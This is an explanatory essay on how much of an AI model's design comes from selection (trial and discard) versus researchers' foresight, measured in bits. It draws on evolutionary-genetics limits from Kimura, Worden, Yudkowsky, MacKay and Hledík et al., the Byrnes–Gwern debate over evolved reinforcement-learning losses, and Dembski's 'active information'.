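# Selection bits and design by foresight in AI research

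## What selection and foresight are, and how AI research uses both

Selection and foresight are two ways of arriving at a design that works. Selection means keeping some variants and discarding others after seeing how they turn out. Foresight means choosing what to try by predicting its effect. Natural selection is the best-known example of the former, while bridge engineers rely mostly on foresight. AI researchers use both, and writers on AI disagree about how much of the finished model is therefore the researchers' own work.

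A combination lock shows the difference between selection and foresight. It has ten switches, each up or down, and only one of the 1,024 settings opens it. Someone who doesn't know the code tries the settings one by one, crossing off each failure, and needs about 512 tries on average. A person who has already read the code opens the lock on the first try.

Both people end up knowing the same thing, and we can measure how much they know in bits. One bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Narrowing 1,024 settings to one takes ten halvings, so identifying the code takes 10 bits. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

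The person without the code gains those bits through failed trials. The first failure rules out one of 1,024 settings, which gives about 0.0014 of a bit. It takes 512 failures to gain one bit and another 256 to gain a second. The settings this person tries are an example of blind variation, in which variants arise without regard to how likely they are to succeed. Selection bits are the information that a process gains by keeping some variants and discarding others. The person with the slip of paper needed none because they had all 10 bits before the first trial.

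A neighbour who has seen how five of the switches are set has only 32 settings left and needs about 16 tries. Half of the 10 bits then come from foresight and half from selection. Most AI research looks more like this case than like either of the other two.

### How researchers make a model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose results depend on numbers called weights. Researchers choose the conditions under which an automatic procedure sets these weights. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of this work for its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices in detail.

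One choice is the data. The Olmo team assembled a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Another is the architecture, the layout of the calculation. Olmo 3 is a transformer, a type of network in which each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In three of every four layers, the team limited how far back a token can draw to a window of 4,096 tokens, to keep running costs manageable. Researchers also choose the objective, the score that training is meant to improve. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next token. Later stages can use a different one, such as a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems.

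Gradient descent then sets the model's weights. The computer runs the model on a batch of text, measures the error, works out which direction to change each weight to lower that error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. The main training stage for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model used about 8 million tokens per batch and took well over half a million such steps.

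So researchers try out changes to the data, architecture, objective and settings, rather than trying out weights. They work in a research loop, in which they propose a change, train a model with it, and keep or drop the change. According to *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), machine learning researchers "change code, launch experiments, read results, and choose the next move".

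*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that trains and shares open models, is a practical account of the loop. A team starts from a recipe that others have already proven, tests one promising change against it, and adopts the change only if the test shows that it helps. The team then tests the next change against the improved recipe. Choosing which changes to test takes foresight, because no team has the time or computing power to test everything. The tests are needed because these guesses can be wrong. For example, adding a large archive of scientific papers to the training data does not reliably produce a stronger model and can make a small one worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

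The Olmo report describes a case where the bits of selection are easy to count. In one of the later training stages, the team was unsure of the best learning rate, which sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. It ran four candidate rates side by side, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. Keeping one of four equally promising candidates yields 2 bits of selection. At the $2 per processor-hour that the team uses elsewhere in the report, those 2 bits cost about $74,000. The team says it had to run more experiments because theory for these later stages is less developed. It had still used foresight to narrow the range of possible rates before testing these four.

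Researchers sometimes test a prediction with a trial, then use the result to improve the next prediction as well as to choose between settings. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI team fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to predict the best learning rate and batch size for much longer ones. If the predicted batch size was near the best, halving it and recalculating the learning rate should not have helped. The team trained both versions on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller batch did better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other 48, so the team changed the data on which it measured error when fitting the formula.

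AI agents now run the loop too. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left an agent to work for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Critics replied that this was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods that automate the search for good model designs. According to Kahn, AutoML systems tend to use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try, while Karpathy's agent could read research papers, form hypotheses and learn from its earlier experiments. The AutoML systems are therefore closer to the person with no code for the lock.

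Selection and foresight can be separated. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) describe a plain automated loop that proposes a change, trains with it and keeps it if the score improves. They added a step before the training run, in which a language model compares several proposals in pairs and picks the one most likely to help. In their live experiments, this prediction step eliminated four of five proposals with a few queries to a language model, and only the remaining one got a training run.

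### Where natural selection enters

In natural selection, mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, and the balance of traits in a population shifts because some carriers leave more offspring than others. The only feedback is which carriers survive and reproduce, so the number of variants discarded limits how much information selection can add. Applying that limit to AI requires deciding which part of AI development corresponds to evolution, and there are two common answers.

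| In biology | If the research loop matches evolution | If gradient descent matches evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Researchers keep or drop changes | Gradient descent adjusts the weights |
| What it alters | Genome: the training code | Genome: the weights |
| Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent | Whatever the trained model learns in use |

The right-hand column is appealing because gradient descent and evolution both proceed by small local changes, and both have produced complicated things that no person wrote. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes prefers the middle column, which puts engineers in evolution's place. CuriousApe11 (2023) gives a short reason for this view in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong. Evolution worked on the brain's layout, starting state and learning rules.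 In AI, researchers choose these things, and gradient descent is one of the learning rules they choose.

AI research still resembles evolution only loosely. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most species, everything an animal has learned is then lost when it dies. AI developers instead tune the training recipe on small models and then use a lot of computing on one large run. Pope doubts that all the computing used to tune GPT-4 equalled that of the final training run. The research loop plays the role of evolution in this comparison, but each trial involves far fewer learning steps, and researchers remember the results of earlier trials.

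The middle column is the relevant one for the question of human influence, because researchers act on a model mainly through the research loop. In a count of selection bits in AI research, the variants are proposed changes to training, and the discards are the changes researchers tried and dropped. The right-hand column is relevant to a separate dispute about whether a trained model will end up pursuing its training objective.

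### Selective and predictive optimisation

Raymond Douglas drew the general distinction on LessWrong in *Optimisation* (2026). When something is very good at reaching an outcome, its behaviour may come from predictions about how to reach that outcome or from a process of selection. Bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics through selection, while a hacker looking for a way into a secure system uses prediction. Douglas is concerned that people who mistake selection for prediction tend to see intention where there is none, expect the result to work in new circumstances when it may not, and overlook how much trial and error went into it.

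Douglas adds that the division is "not a perfect binary" and that the two are often mixed. Dog breeding is one example: the breeder has an aim and can predict roughly which matings will serve it, but still depends on the variation in the litter. In a separate comment, Douglas describes a middle ground of cultural selection, in which people followed food-preparation tricks and social norms that worked without knowing why. AI research is somewhat similar. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama 3 started from Llama 2. A team that starts from such a recipe inherits, as Hugging Face puts it, the knowledge from thousands of earlier experiments. A researcher's apparent foresight may therefore come partly from runs that other people tried and discarded.

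Gradient descent does not fit the scheme well. Douglas lists it as selective, at least when it trains a network to play Atari games. One commenter objected that it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. Another answered that it can be seen as selecting among all the small steps available at each moment, with little or no foresight about where they lead. For counting bits, the objection is stronger, because gradient descent calculates a direction from the error and leaves no failed variants to count. According to another comment, a predictive process can set up a selective one, as when an art lover organises a contest expecting it to turn up good art. This is closer to how AI research works, since researchers predict that certain data and a certain objective will yield a good model, then leave the weights to an automatic procedure.

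Abram Demski's earlier *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes processes by how many attempts they get. A selection process can produce any option, score it and try again, and only the final choice matters. A controller gets one path. For example, a heat-seeking missile has to steer with whatever its sensors detect along the way and cannot try many flights and keep the best. A process moves from selection towards control as each trial takes more resources. If trials take almost none, one can check every option and choose the best. As the resources needed for a trial grow without limit, filtering becomes impossible, and one can only pick a single option and try to make it a good one.

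AI research covers much of that range within a single project. The Olmo team made many decisions about data using models of at most a billion weights, where testing an idea that fails takes little compute. It developed the whole recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-weight model, whose first three stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. Nobody trains a model that large a hundred times to keep the best, so at that size the researchers have little room for selection, as with the missile, and depend on what they learned from the small runs.

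Demski also points out that optimisation is harder to measure in a controller than in a selection process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Opening the lock means hitting one setting in 1,024, which is 10 bits. This measure is fairly objective for a selection process, because the options are laid out and one can compare the result with a random pick. A controller takes only one path, so any figure depends on a judgement about what else might have happened. The same is true for a researcher who makes one well-informed choice and never tries the alternatives.

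### The question and three views of it

People disagree about whether comparing AI research with natural selection understates how much people influence the models they build. One view is that selection bits are the right measure, so researchers, like natural selection, can add only as much information to a design as their discarded trials allow. Another is that design escapes this limit, because researchers predict what will work before they try it and a single decision about data, architecture or objective can change billions of weights. A third is that researchers set up training but do not design what it produces, and much of what a model turns out to be is something nobody decided.

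## The case that selection gains no more than its discards allow

Suppose someone who doesn't know the code sets the lock's ten switches at random 100 times. Each setting has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening it. The chance that at least one of the hundred opens it is slightly less than 100 in 1,024, because some settings may repeat. A hundred tries therefore make success at most 100 times as likely as a single try does.

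The same reasoning covers any process that produces N variants blindly and keeps one. Let p be the chance that a single blind variant has some feature. The kept variant can have that feature only if at least one of the N variants has it, and the chance of that is at most N × p. Selection therefore makes any given result at most N times as likely as it would be if the process kept a variant at random. Each doubling is one bit, so selection gains at most log₂ N bits.

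Selection usually works in rounds, with the winner of one round as the starting point for the next. Selection among n variants makes any given winner at most n times more likely. Over k rounds these factors multiply, so the final result becomes at most nᵏ times more likely, a gain of at most k log₂ n bits. The same 1,000 variants can therefore yield very different numbers of bits depending on how a breeder or researcher divides them into rounds.

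| Rounds | Variants in each round | Most bits selection can gain | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.97 | 999 |
| 10 | 100 | 66 | 990 |
| 100 | 10 | 332 | 900 |
| 500 | 2 | 500 | 500 |

The number of bits gained by selection never exceeds the number of variants discarded. A round that keeps one of n variants discards n − 1, so a round with two variants discards one and gains at most one bit. Each further variant adds one discard but less than one bit. A third adds at most 0.58 of a bit, and later ones add even less. Choosing between two variants in each round therefore allows the highest possible ratio, one bit per discard.

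These figures are upper limits, and a noisy test yields much less. If a test picks the better of two variants only 75% of the time, each pair yields about 0.19 bits.

Bits also measure how unlikely a result is rather than how good it is. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 will on average score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Making a thousand times as many variants therefore raises the winner's advantage by only about half. Selecting in rounds helps here too. The better of two variants averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so 500 successive pairs could gain about 280 standard deviations if the variants in each round differed from one another as much as those in the first, but they stop doing so once the easy improvements run out.

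### Early estimates for evolution

Biologists worked out limits of this kind decades ago. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information by how improbable an organism's genes would be if they had come together by chance. This is the measure used above. He related the rate at which this information accumulates to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one.

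*Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) gives the formula for the gain per generation, in bits, as the load divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If selection removes half of each generation, the load is about 0.69 and the gain is one bit. Kimura estimated the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At roughly one generation a year, this adds up to about 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. The load estimate depends on a hypothesis that evolution tends to minimise the total load, so the 0.29 is less certain than the formula.

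Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and restated it in a postscript in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each pair of parents has four offspring on average, the species can gain at most about one bit per generation in the long run. With eight offspring, the limit is two bits. Worden counts information in bodies and behaviour, because DNA can change without affecting either. A species whose eyes are half blue and half brown gains one bit when all its members come to have blue eyes. It also gains one bit when the spread of its members' weights narrows from 10 kilograms to 5.

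Actual gains may be far below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would almost never arise together by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of 4 bits each, with each stage raising fitness by 2%. About one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage its descendants need around 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, for a gain of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden's figure leaves out the time each improvement takes to arise.

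### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) introduced the limit to readers interested in AI. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, two of the children, or one in eight, survive to reproduce, so selection supplies 3 bits. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at about one bit per generation, because they have fewer children and selection is far from perfect at keeping the fittest. The whole gene pool has to share that bit, so a mutation that gives its carriers 50% more offspring competes with one that gives 1% more for the same limited amount of selection.

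Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how much meaningful DNA this could support. Copying errors damage working genes, and selection has to remove the damage. He used a rule from population genetics called "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier at once causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death, so on average it also causes one death. Every working base of DNA therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however important it is.

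Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases in each generation. Yudkowsky concluded that one bit of selection could protect at most 100 million bases. Each base holds 2 bits, so the meaningful human DNA would fit into 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and on this argument nearly all of them would be junk.

Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation to check the argument, and the results didn't match. Each pair of parents in it had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the information selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the rate of errors quadrupled the capacity, where Yudkowsky's argument implied that it should only double. If this were true in general, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew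 the 25-megabyte calculation but kept the rough figure of one bit per generation, which seemed to fit the observed pace of evolution. (Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had a separate objection, about what counts as meaningful information.)

A later summary on LessWrong explains the mistake. It may take a death to remove a mutation, but the same death can remove many others. Suppose the animals in a population carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations each. With random mating, the number per animal has a standard deviation of about 100. Removing the half with the most mutations then lowers the average by about 80. If each death removed only one mutation, the average would fall by about one.

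Chris Watkins derived the inverse-square rule mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). In the paper's thought experiment, a prisoner called Alice can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce over many generations and then releases them. Her friend Bob catches one, reads its genome and works out what she was selecting for. The amount of information she can send him this way measures how much information selection can put into a genome. For a mutation rate u, this capacity is proportional to 1/u² when the flies reproduce sexually. Without sex, it is at most of order 1/u times the logarithm of the population size. The larger capacity requires a population of more than about 1/(4u), which is 25 million animals at the mammalian error rate.

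### The dispute over sex

Yudkowsky's mistake was about how much information selection can maintain. A similar dispute concerns how fast selection can add it. According to Worden, the physicist David MacKay argued in 1999, and again in a 2003 textbook, that sexual reproduction lets a species gain information far faster than one bit per generation.

MacKay's model has a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, the gain is on the order of the square root of G, which is around 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million sites.

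Random genomes have about 50 million good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000. When the survivors mate, their genes recombine and the children vary about as much as the previous generation did, so the next round of selection can add another 4,000. Clones resemble their parents, so selection has little variation to act on until new mutations arise.

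MacKay counts good sites, whereas Kimura's bits measure improbability. A rise of 4,000 good sites is less than one standard deviation among random genomes, so it is worth only about half a bit. But the number of bits grows with the square of the rise. After 100 generations the average would be about 80 standard deviations above where it started, for a total of about 4,600 bits, or 46 per generation. The model breaks the one-bit rule by either measure.

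This is compatible with the arithmetic of contests. A clone has one ancestor in each earlier generation, so its genome has come through one contest per generation. A sexually produced animal has two parents and four grandparents, so it inherits from the winners of many contests, and its genome can reflect many more discards than a clone's.

Worden replied that MacKay's additive fitness is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so adding up independent good bases can't improve it. The enzymes in a chain of chemical reactions all have to work, which makes fitness more like a product than a sum. In an eye or a brain, one misplaced part can make all the others useless. Worden also notes that a good version of a gene can take many generations to arise.

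The objection about parts that must fit together is a good one, but the objection about products is weaker. If every good gene multiplies fitness by the same small factor, the animals with the most good genes are still the fittest, and removing the less fit half removes the same animals as in MacKay's model. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated such a case with only 40 individuals, free mixing of genes, and 1,000 sites that each multiplied fitness by 1.01 when good. Selection maintained 88 bits in the population with very little variation in fitness. They also cite genetic studies in which many small effects across the genome shape a single trait. MacKay's assumption describes a single protein poorly, but it is more reasonable for traits like these.

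### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues also proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual reproduction. They measure, in bits, how far selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states from what they would be by chance alone. If selection fixes ten DNA bases exactly, it adds 20 bits. It can add just as much by slightly changing the odds at many bases.

In each generation, the gain is at most

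k × N × C

where N is the population size and C is the variation in fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is also in bits. To calculate it, take each type of animal's share of the population, multiply by its fitness relative to the average and by the base-2 logarithm of that relative fitness, and add up the results. If half the population reproduces at twice the average rate and the other half leaves no offspring, C is one bit. If every animal has the same expected number of offspring, C is zero.

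The general bound grows with population size because selection acts on the choice of parents for every member of the next generation. Each choice can carry up to C bits, and there are N or 2N such choices. Kimura's and Worden's limits allow about C bits for the whole population, so the general bound is larger by a factor of about N.

Selection gets close to the larger bound only when it is weak. Suppose a new mutation appears in one member of a population of 100. By chance alone, it has a 1 in 100 probability of eventually spreading to the whole population. A breeder could make this certain by letting only the carrier reproduce. The gain would be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and C in that generation would also be 6.6 bits, so selection would gain one bit of information for each bit of fitness variation, as in the old limit. If selection gives the mutation a slight advantage over many generations,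 it can gain up to 100 times as much information for the same total fitness variation. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its effect is to make the mutation spread faster, which doesn't affect whether it eventually spreads to the whole population.

The limit on evolution therefore depends on the number of selective choices in the whole population and on how much fitness varies, so one bit per generation is not a general law. Hledík and colleagues give the example of a population of 10,000 with a fitness variation of only 0.03 bits. The formula then allows 600 bits per generation, which is 600 times the figure Yudkowsky gave for mammals, with much weaker selection. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. They think it unlikely that this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and some may have reversed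 earlier gains.

### The limit in a research loop

A research team that carries one recipe forward is easier to analyse than a population of animals, because each round has a single winner. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes in a year, in 50 rounds of 20, and keeps the best change from each round. Each round yields at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so the year's selection yields at most 216 bits from 950 discards. If the team instead compares each change with its current recipe and keeps the better of the two, the maximum rises to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about enough to store a sentence of plain text.

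Suppose 1,000 such teams work for ten years. They make 10 million comparisons, which can yield at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160 billion bits. Selection by all the teams would supply at most one bit for every 16,000 in the model's file.

Teams also copy ideas from each other, much as sexual reproduction combines genes from different ancestors. This lets one team's recipe benefit from many teams' discards, but it doesn't raise the field's total, which already includes every comparison, including decisions to adopt another team's recipe. Hledík and colleagues make a related point about artificial selection and genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution. In both cases, the number of plants, animals or candidate solutions is one measure of the resources used, and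 the maximum rate of gain is proportional to that number.

Much of the case for selection bits as the right measure is that the limit assumes so little. It doesn't depend on how the selector judges the variants or on what the variants contain. An experienced researcher and a simple scoring program, given the same 20 blind proposals, can each gain at most 4.3 bits by choosing one. The researcher may get closer to that limit by recognising the best proposal more reliably, but can't choose one outside the 20. Likewise, deciding whether to keep a new data mix gains at most one bit, as does deciding whether to keep a new learning rate.

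The limit also lets us compare evolution with research. Worden supposes, for illustration, that about a tenth of a bit per generation went into the design of the nervous system. Over some 100 million generations of animals with brains, this gives an upper limit of about 10 million bits for the design of any animal brain. The imaginary research field reaches the same limit in ten years, though the exact match is an accident of the invented numbers. Someone who holds this view can say that researchers do what evolution does, only much faster.

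Some researchers seem to know in advance which change will work. A defender of the limit can attribute much of this knowledge to earlier trials, often other people's, whose discards are included in a count covering the field's whole history. Crediting the researchers separately for a good first guess would count the same bits twice. This explanation works if the earlier proposals were blind and the researchers learned nothing from each trial except which variant won. Any further advantage is foresight, and the limit does not apply to foresight bits.

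### Pope's comparison of steps

Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also compares evolution with learning within a lifetime. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly start to grow much faster, as human abilities did once culture took off. Pope argues that the human case had a special cause, because the brain updates over a billion times for each step of evolution, giving learning within a lifetime "billions of times more optimization power" than evolution itself applied.

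Culture then let people pass on some of what they had learned instead of losing it all at death. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope sees no similar reserve of untapped learning in AI, because AI developers divide their computing so differently.

Pope's essay doesn't confirm that selection contributes almost nothing compared with the learning it sets up. Its ratio of a billion to one compares steps of learning with steps of evolution, and the two kinds of step need not gain the same number of bits. One generation of selection could yield 0.29 bits on Kimura's estimate, or as much as 600 in the example from Hledík and colleagues. A brain update might record something new or merely repeat what the brain already knew. Pope thinks that each brain update is probably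 better at accumulating information than a generation of evolution, but doesn't estimate how many bits either one gains, so the ratio of steps can't be turned into a ratio of bits.

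## The case that design by foresight escapes that limit

People who think design escapes the log₂ N limit believe that most of the information in an AI system's design comes from foresight, which doesn't require discarding candidates in the current project.

### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes made this case in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the essay that puts engineers in evolution's place and compares their training code to a genome. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can.)

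Byrnes argued against the forecast that an automated search would invent the learning algorithm for AGI and that people would not understand how it worked. Past engineering counts against this forecast. The people who built flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tested their ideas, but they didn't evolve wing designs over generations of selection. According to Byrnes, people also invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm.

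Byrnes thinks this pattern exists because automated search works best for things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second but has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms are the opposite, because one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind them are fairly simple.

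The length of each trial limits how many bits a search can gain, because a learning algorithm has to learn for a while before it can be tested. Byrnes expects that an early candidate for AGI would need weeks or months, perhaps over a year, to build an understanding of the world from nothing. At one trial a month, a search makes 120 comparisons in ten years and gains at most 120 bits. Byrnes speaks of "only dozens of bits", which is enough to tune some settings in a human-written design but probably not enough to produce a new kind of learning algorithm. Programmers would also be unlikely to wait for such a search. They would look at each result, work out what went wrong and test a fix on a small scale.

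Running many trials at once still yields few bits. A search that tested 1,000 candidates every month and kept the best would gain at most 10 bits a month. Over ten years that adds up to 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, which is about two lines of code.

Byrnes therefore accepts the limit on selection and builds on it. If selection can supply only a few hundred bits and the finished design contains far more, the rest must have come from elsewhere, and Byrnes says it came from the engineers.

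### A search that wrote part of a learning algorithm

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in a comment that Byrnes had ignored research in which automated searches invented learning methods. One of Gwern's examples was the search in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021).

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for its actions. In the type that Co-Reyes and colleagues studied, a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Gradient descent improves these estimates by lowering a loss, a formula for how wrong they are. The team used an evolutionary search to find this formula.

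Each candidate formula combined up to 20 operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of them. The search kept a population of 300 formulas. At each step it picked 25 at random, copied the best one and usually changed one operation in the copy at random. The copy then replaced the oldest formula in the population. To score a formula, the computer used it to train a network on small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The search evaluated about 20,000 formulas in 72 hours on 300 processors.

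In a run that started from random formulas and used two training tasks, the search arrived at a formula that researchers already knew, the temporal-difference (TD) loss:

(Q(s, a) − (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)))²

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. The action yields a reward r and leads to a new situation, s′. The loss compares the original estimate with r plus γ times the estimate for the best action in s′. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the team trained on the pole-balancing task alone, the search found the same formula without the discount.

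Gwern asked why this wasn't a case of evolutionary search inventing TD learning. Byrnes replied that anyone who wanted to run the finished algorithm would first need to write probably thousands of lines of ordinary code for the network, the way it chooses actions, its store of past experience and gradient descent. The search supplied only the loss formula, which Byrnes estimated at no more than 104 bits, or 13 bytes.

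That estimate may be too low. Choosing one of the 26 available operations 20 times takes 94 bits, and choosing the inputs to each operation takes more, so the maximum could be nearer 200 bits. Even so, the formula would take up less space than a typical line of code.

Byrnes also pointed out that TD learning was among the options because the team had put it there. Co-Reyes and colleagues say their search language should be able to express existing algorithms. This kind of preparation is common. According to *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, the introduction to a set of journal articles, evolutionary algorithms generally give satisfactory results only after people have tuned them extensively and tailored them to the problem.

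Byrnes's reply shows that the search did a small part of the design work, though it still picked TD learning from a vast number of possible formulas. The set of possible formulas, which people had defined, kept the number of bits low. With 20,000 candidates, the limit of one bit per discard would have allowed far more than 104 or even 200 bits.

The search did better when the researchers gave it more of what they knew. Starting runs from the TD loss used in DQN, an existing algorithm, raised the final training score by 40%. One of these runs produced a new loss that discourages overestimates by adding a tenth of Q(s, a) to the TD loss. On the Atari game Road Runner, which was not among the training tasks, the new loss scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN.

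The added term takes only a few bits to specify, but it affects every adjustment to every weight in the network. Choices of data and architecture can have similarly wide effects, which is part of the case for the influence of design. But this term was found through random changes and selection, so the large effects of a small decision are not evidence that anyone foresaw them.

### Dividing the bits between foresight and selection

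Foresight and selection can be measured on the same scale. Let p be the probability that a blind proposal succeeds, and q the probability that a researcher's proposal succeeds. Finding a success takes log₂(1/p) bits in total. Since 1/p is equal to q/p multiplied by 1/q, taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/p) = log₂(q/p) + log₂(1/q)

The first term on the right is the number of foresight bits, which measures how many times more likely an informed proposal is to succeed than a blind one. The second term is the number of bits that selection must still supply by discarding failures.

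Suppose a blind proposal has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, or about one in a trillion, and a researcher's proposals succeed one time in eight. The researcher's proposals are 2³⁷ times more likely to succeed, so foresight supplies 37 of the 40 bits. Selection supplies the other three, which takes eight trials on average.

| Chance that one proposal succeeds | Foresight bits | Selection bits | Average number of trials |
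|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.1 trillion (blind) | 0 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 20 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,024 | 30 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1 in 8 | 37 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 39 | 1 | 2 |

Each extra bit of foresight halves the number of trials needed, so foresight is most valuable when trials are expensive, as they are for large models.

The log₂ N limit still applies to selection, but selection now starts from a chance of one in eight instead of one in a trillion. A team that makes 25 such improvements needs about 200 trials and discards about 175 of them. The improvements are worth 1,000 bits, 75 of which came from selection. Design escapes the limit in the sense that 1,000 bits is more than the maximum of 175 that the same number of discards could have yielded with blind proposals.

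Foresight can also contribute a negative number of bits, because a researcher with a mistaken theory may propose changes that are less likely to work than random ones. If the theory makes success eight times less likely, foresight contributes −3 bits and selection has to supply 43 instead of 40.

The trial counts in the table assume that a near miss looks the same as any other failure, as it does with a combination lock. If partial successes score better, a blind process can keep and build on them, and may need far fewer than a trillion trials. The figures also depend on what counts as a blind proposal, so the 37 bits are only as reliable as the estimate of p.

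### Active information and the dispute over evolution

The same formula has been used in arguments about evolution. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) call log₂(1/p) the endogenous information of a problem, log₂(1/q) its exogenous information, and the difference between them, log₂(q/p), the "active information".

One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Someone with eight tries has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, or 13.6 bits. If they know that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the figure falls to 8.6 bits. This knowledge therefore provides 5 bits of active information.

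Active information is broader than foresight bits, because Dembski and Marks also apply it to whole searches. By their measure, 1,024 blind tries at a hard problem have about 10 bits of active information compared with one try, and those bits come from selection. Foresight bits compare one informed proposal with one blind proposal, so they leave out the effect of repeated trials.

William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent agent must have shaped living things. His argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does well on a particular problem must therefore contain information about it. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) extended this reasoning to the task of finding a good search method. Dembski concluded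 that evolution needs a source of information that ordinary evolutionary processes can't supply.

Critics mostly accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Tellgren (2007) noted that the three quantities are renamed logarithms of probabilities. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), Olle Häggström examined an earlier version of the argument, from Dembski's 2002 book, and found it irrelevant to evolutionary biology.

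Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, explained where the active information comes from in a well-known program by Richard Dawkins. The program starts with random letters, copies them with occasional errors and keeps the copy closest to the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel". Random typing would need about 10⁴⁰ tries to produce the phrase. One version of the program needs about 728, an advantage of about 124 bits.

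Those bits come from the program's scoring, because a phrase with more correct letters always scores higher. The copying errors are random, so none of the bits come from foresight about which letter to change. Dawkins did put the target phrase into the program, but Felsenstein argues that in nature, physics may be enough to make small genetic changes usually have small effects. Moving a pebble in a garden disturbs a few blades of grass but doesn't rearrange the trees. If most things interact only weakly, small improvements are possible and natural selection can accumulate them.

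In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein, writing for himself and Tom English, points out that the theorems average over every possible search, including searches that ignore fitness or prefer less fit organisms. Having organisms that reproduce, some leaving more offspring than others, rules out most of those searches, and the rest need no designer to do much better than blind guessing.

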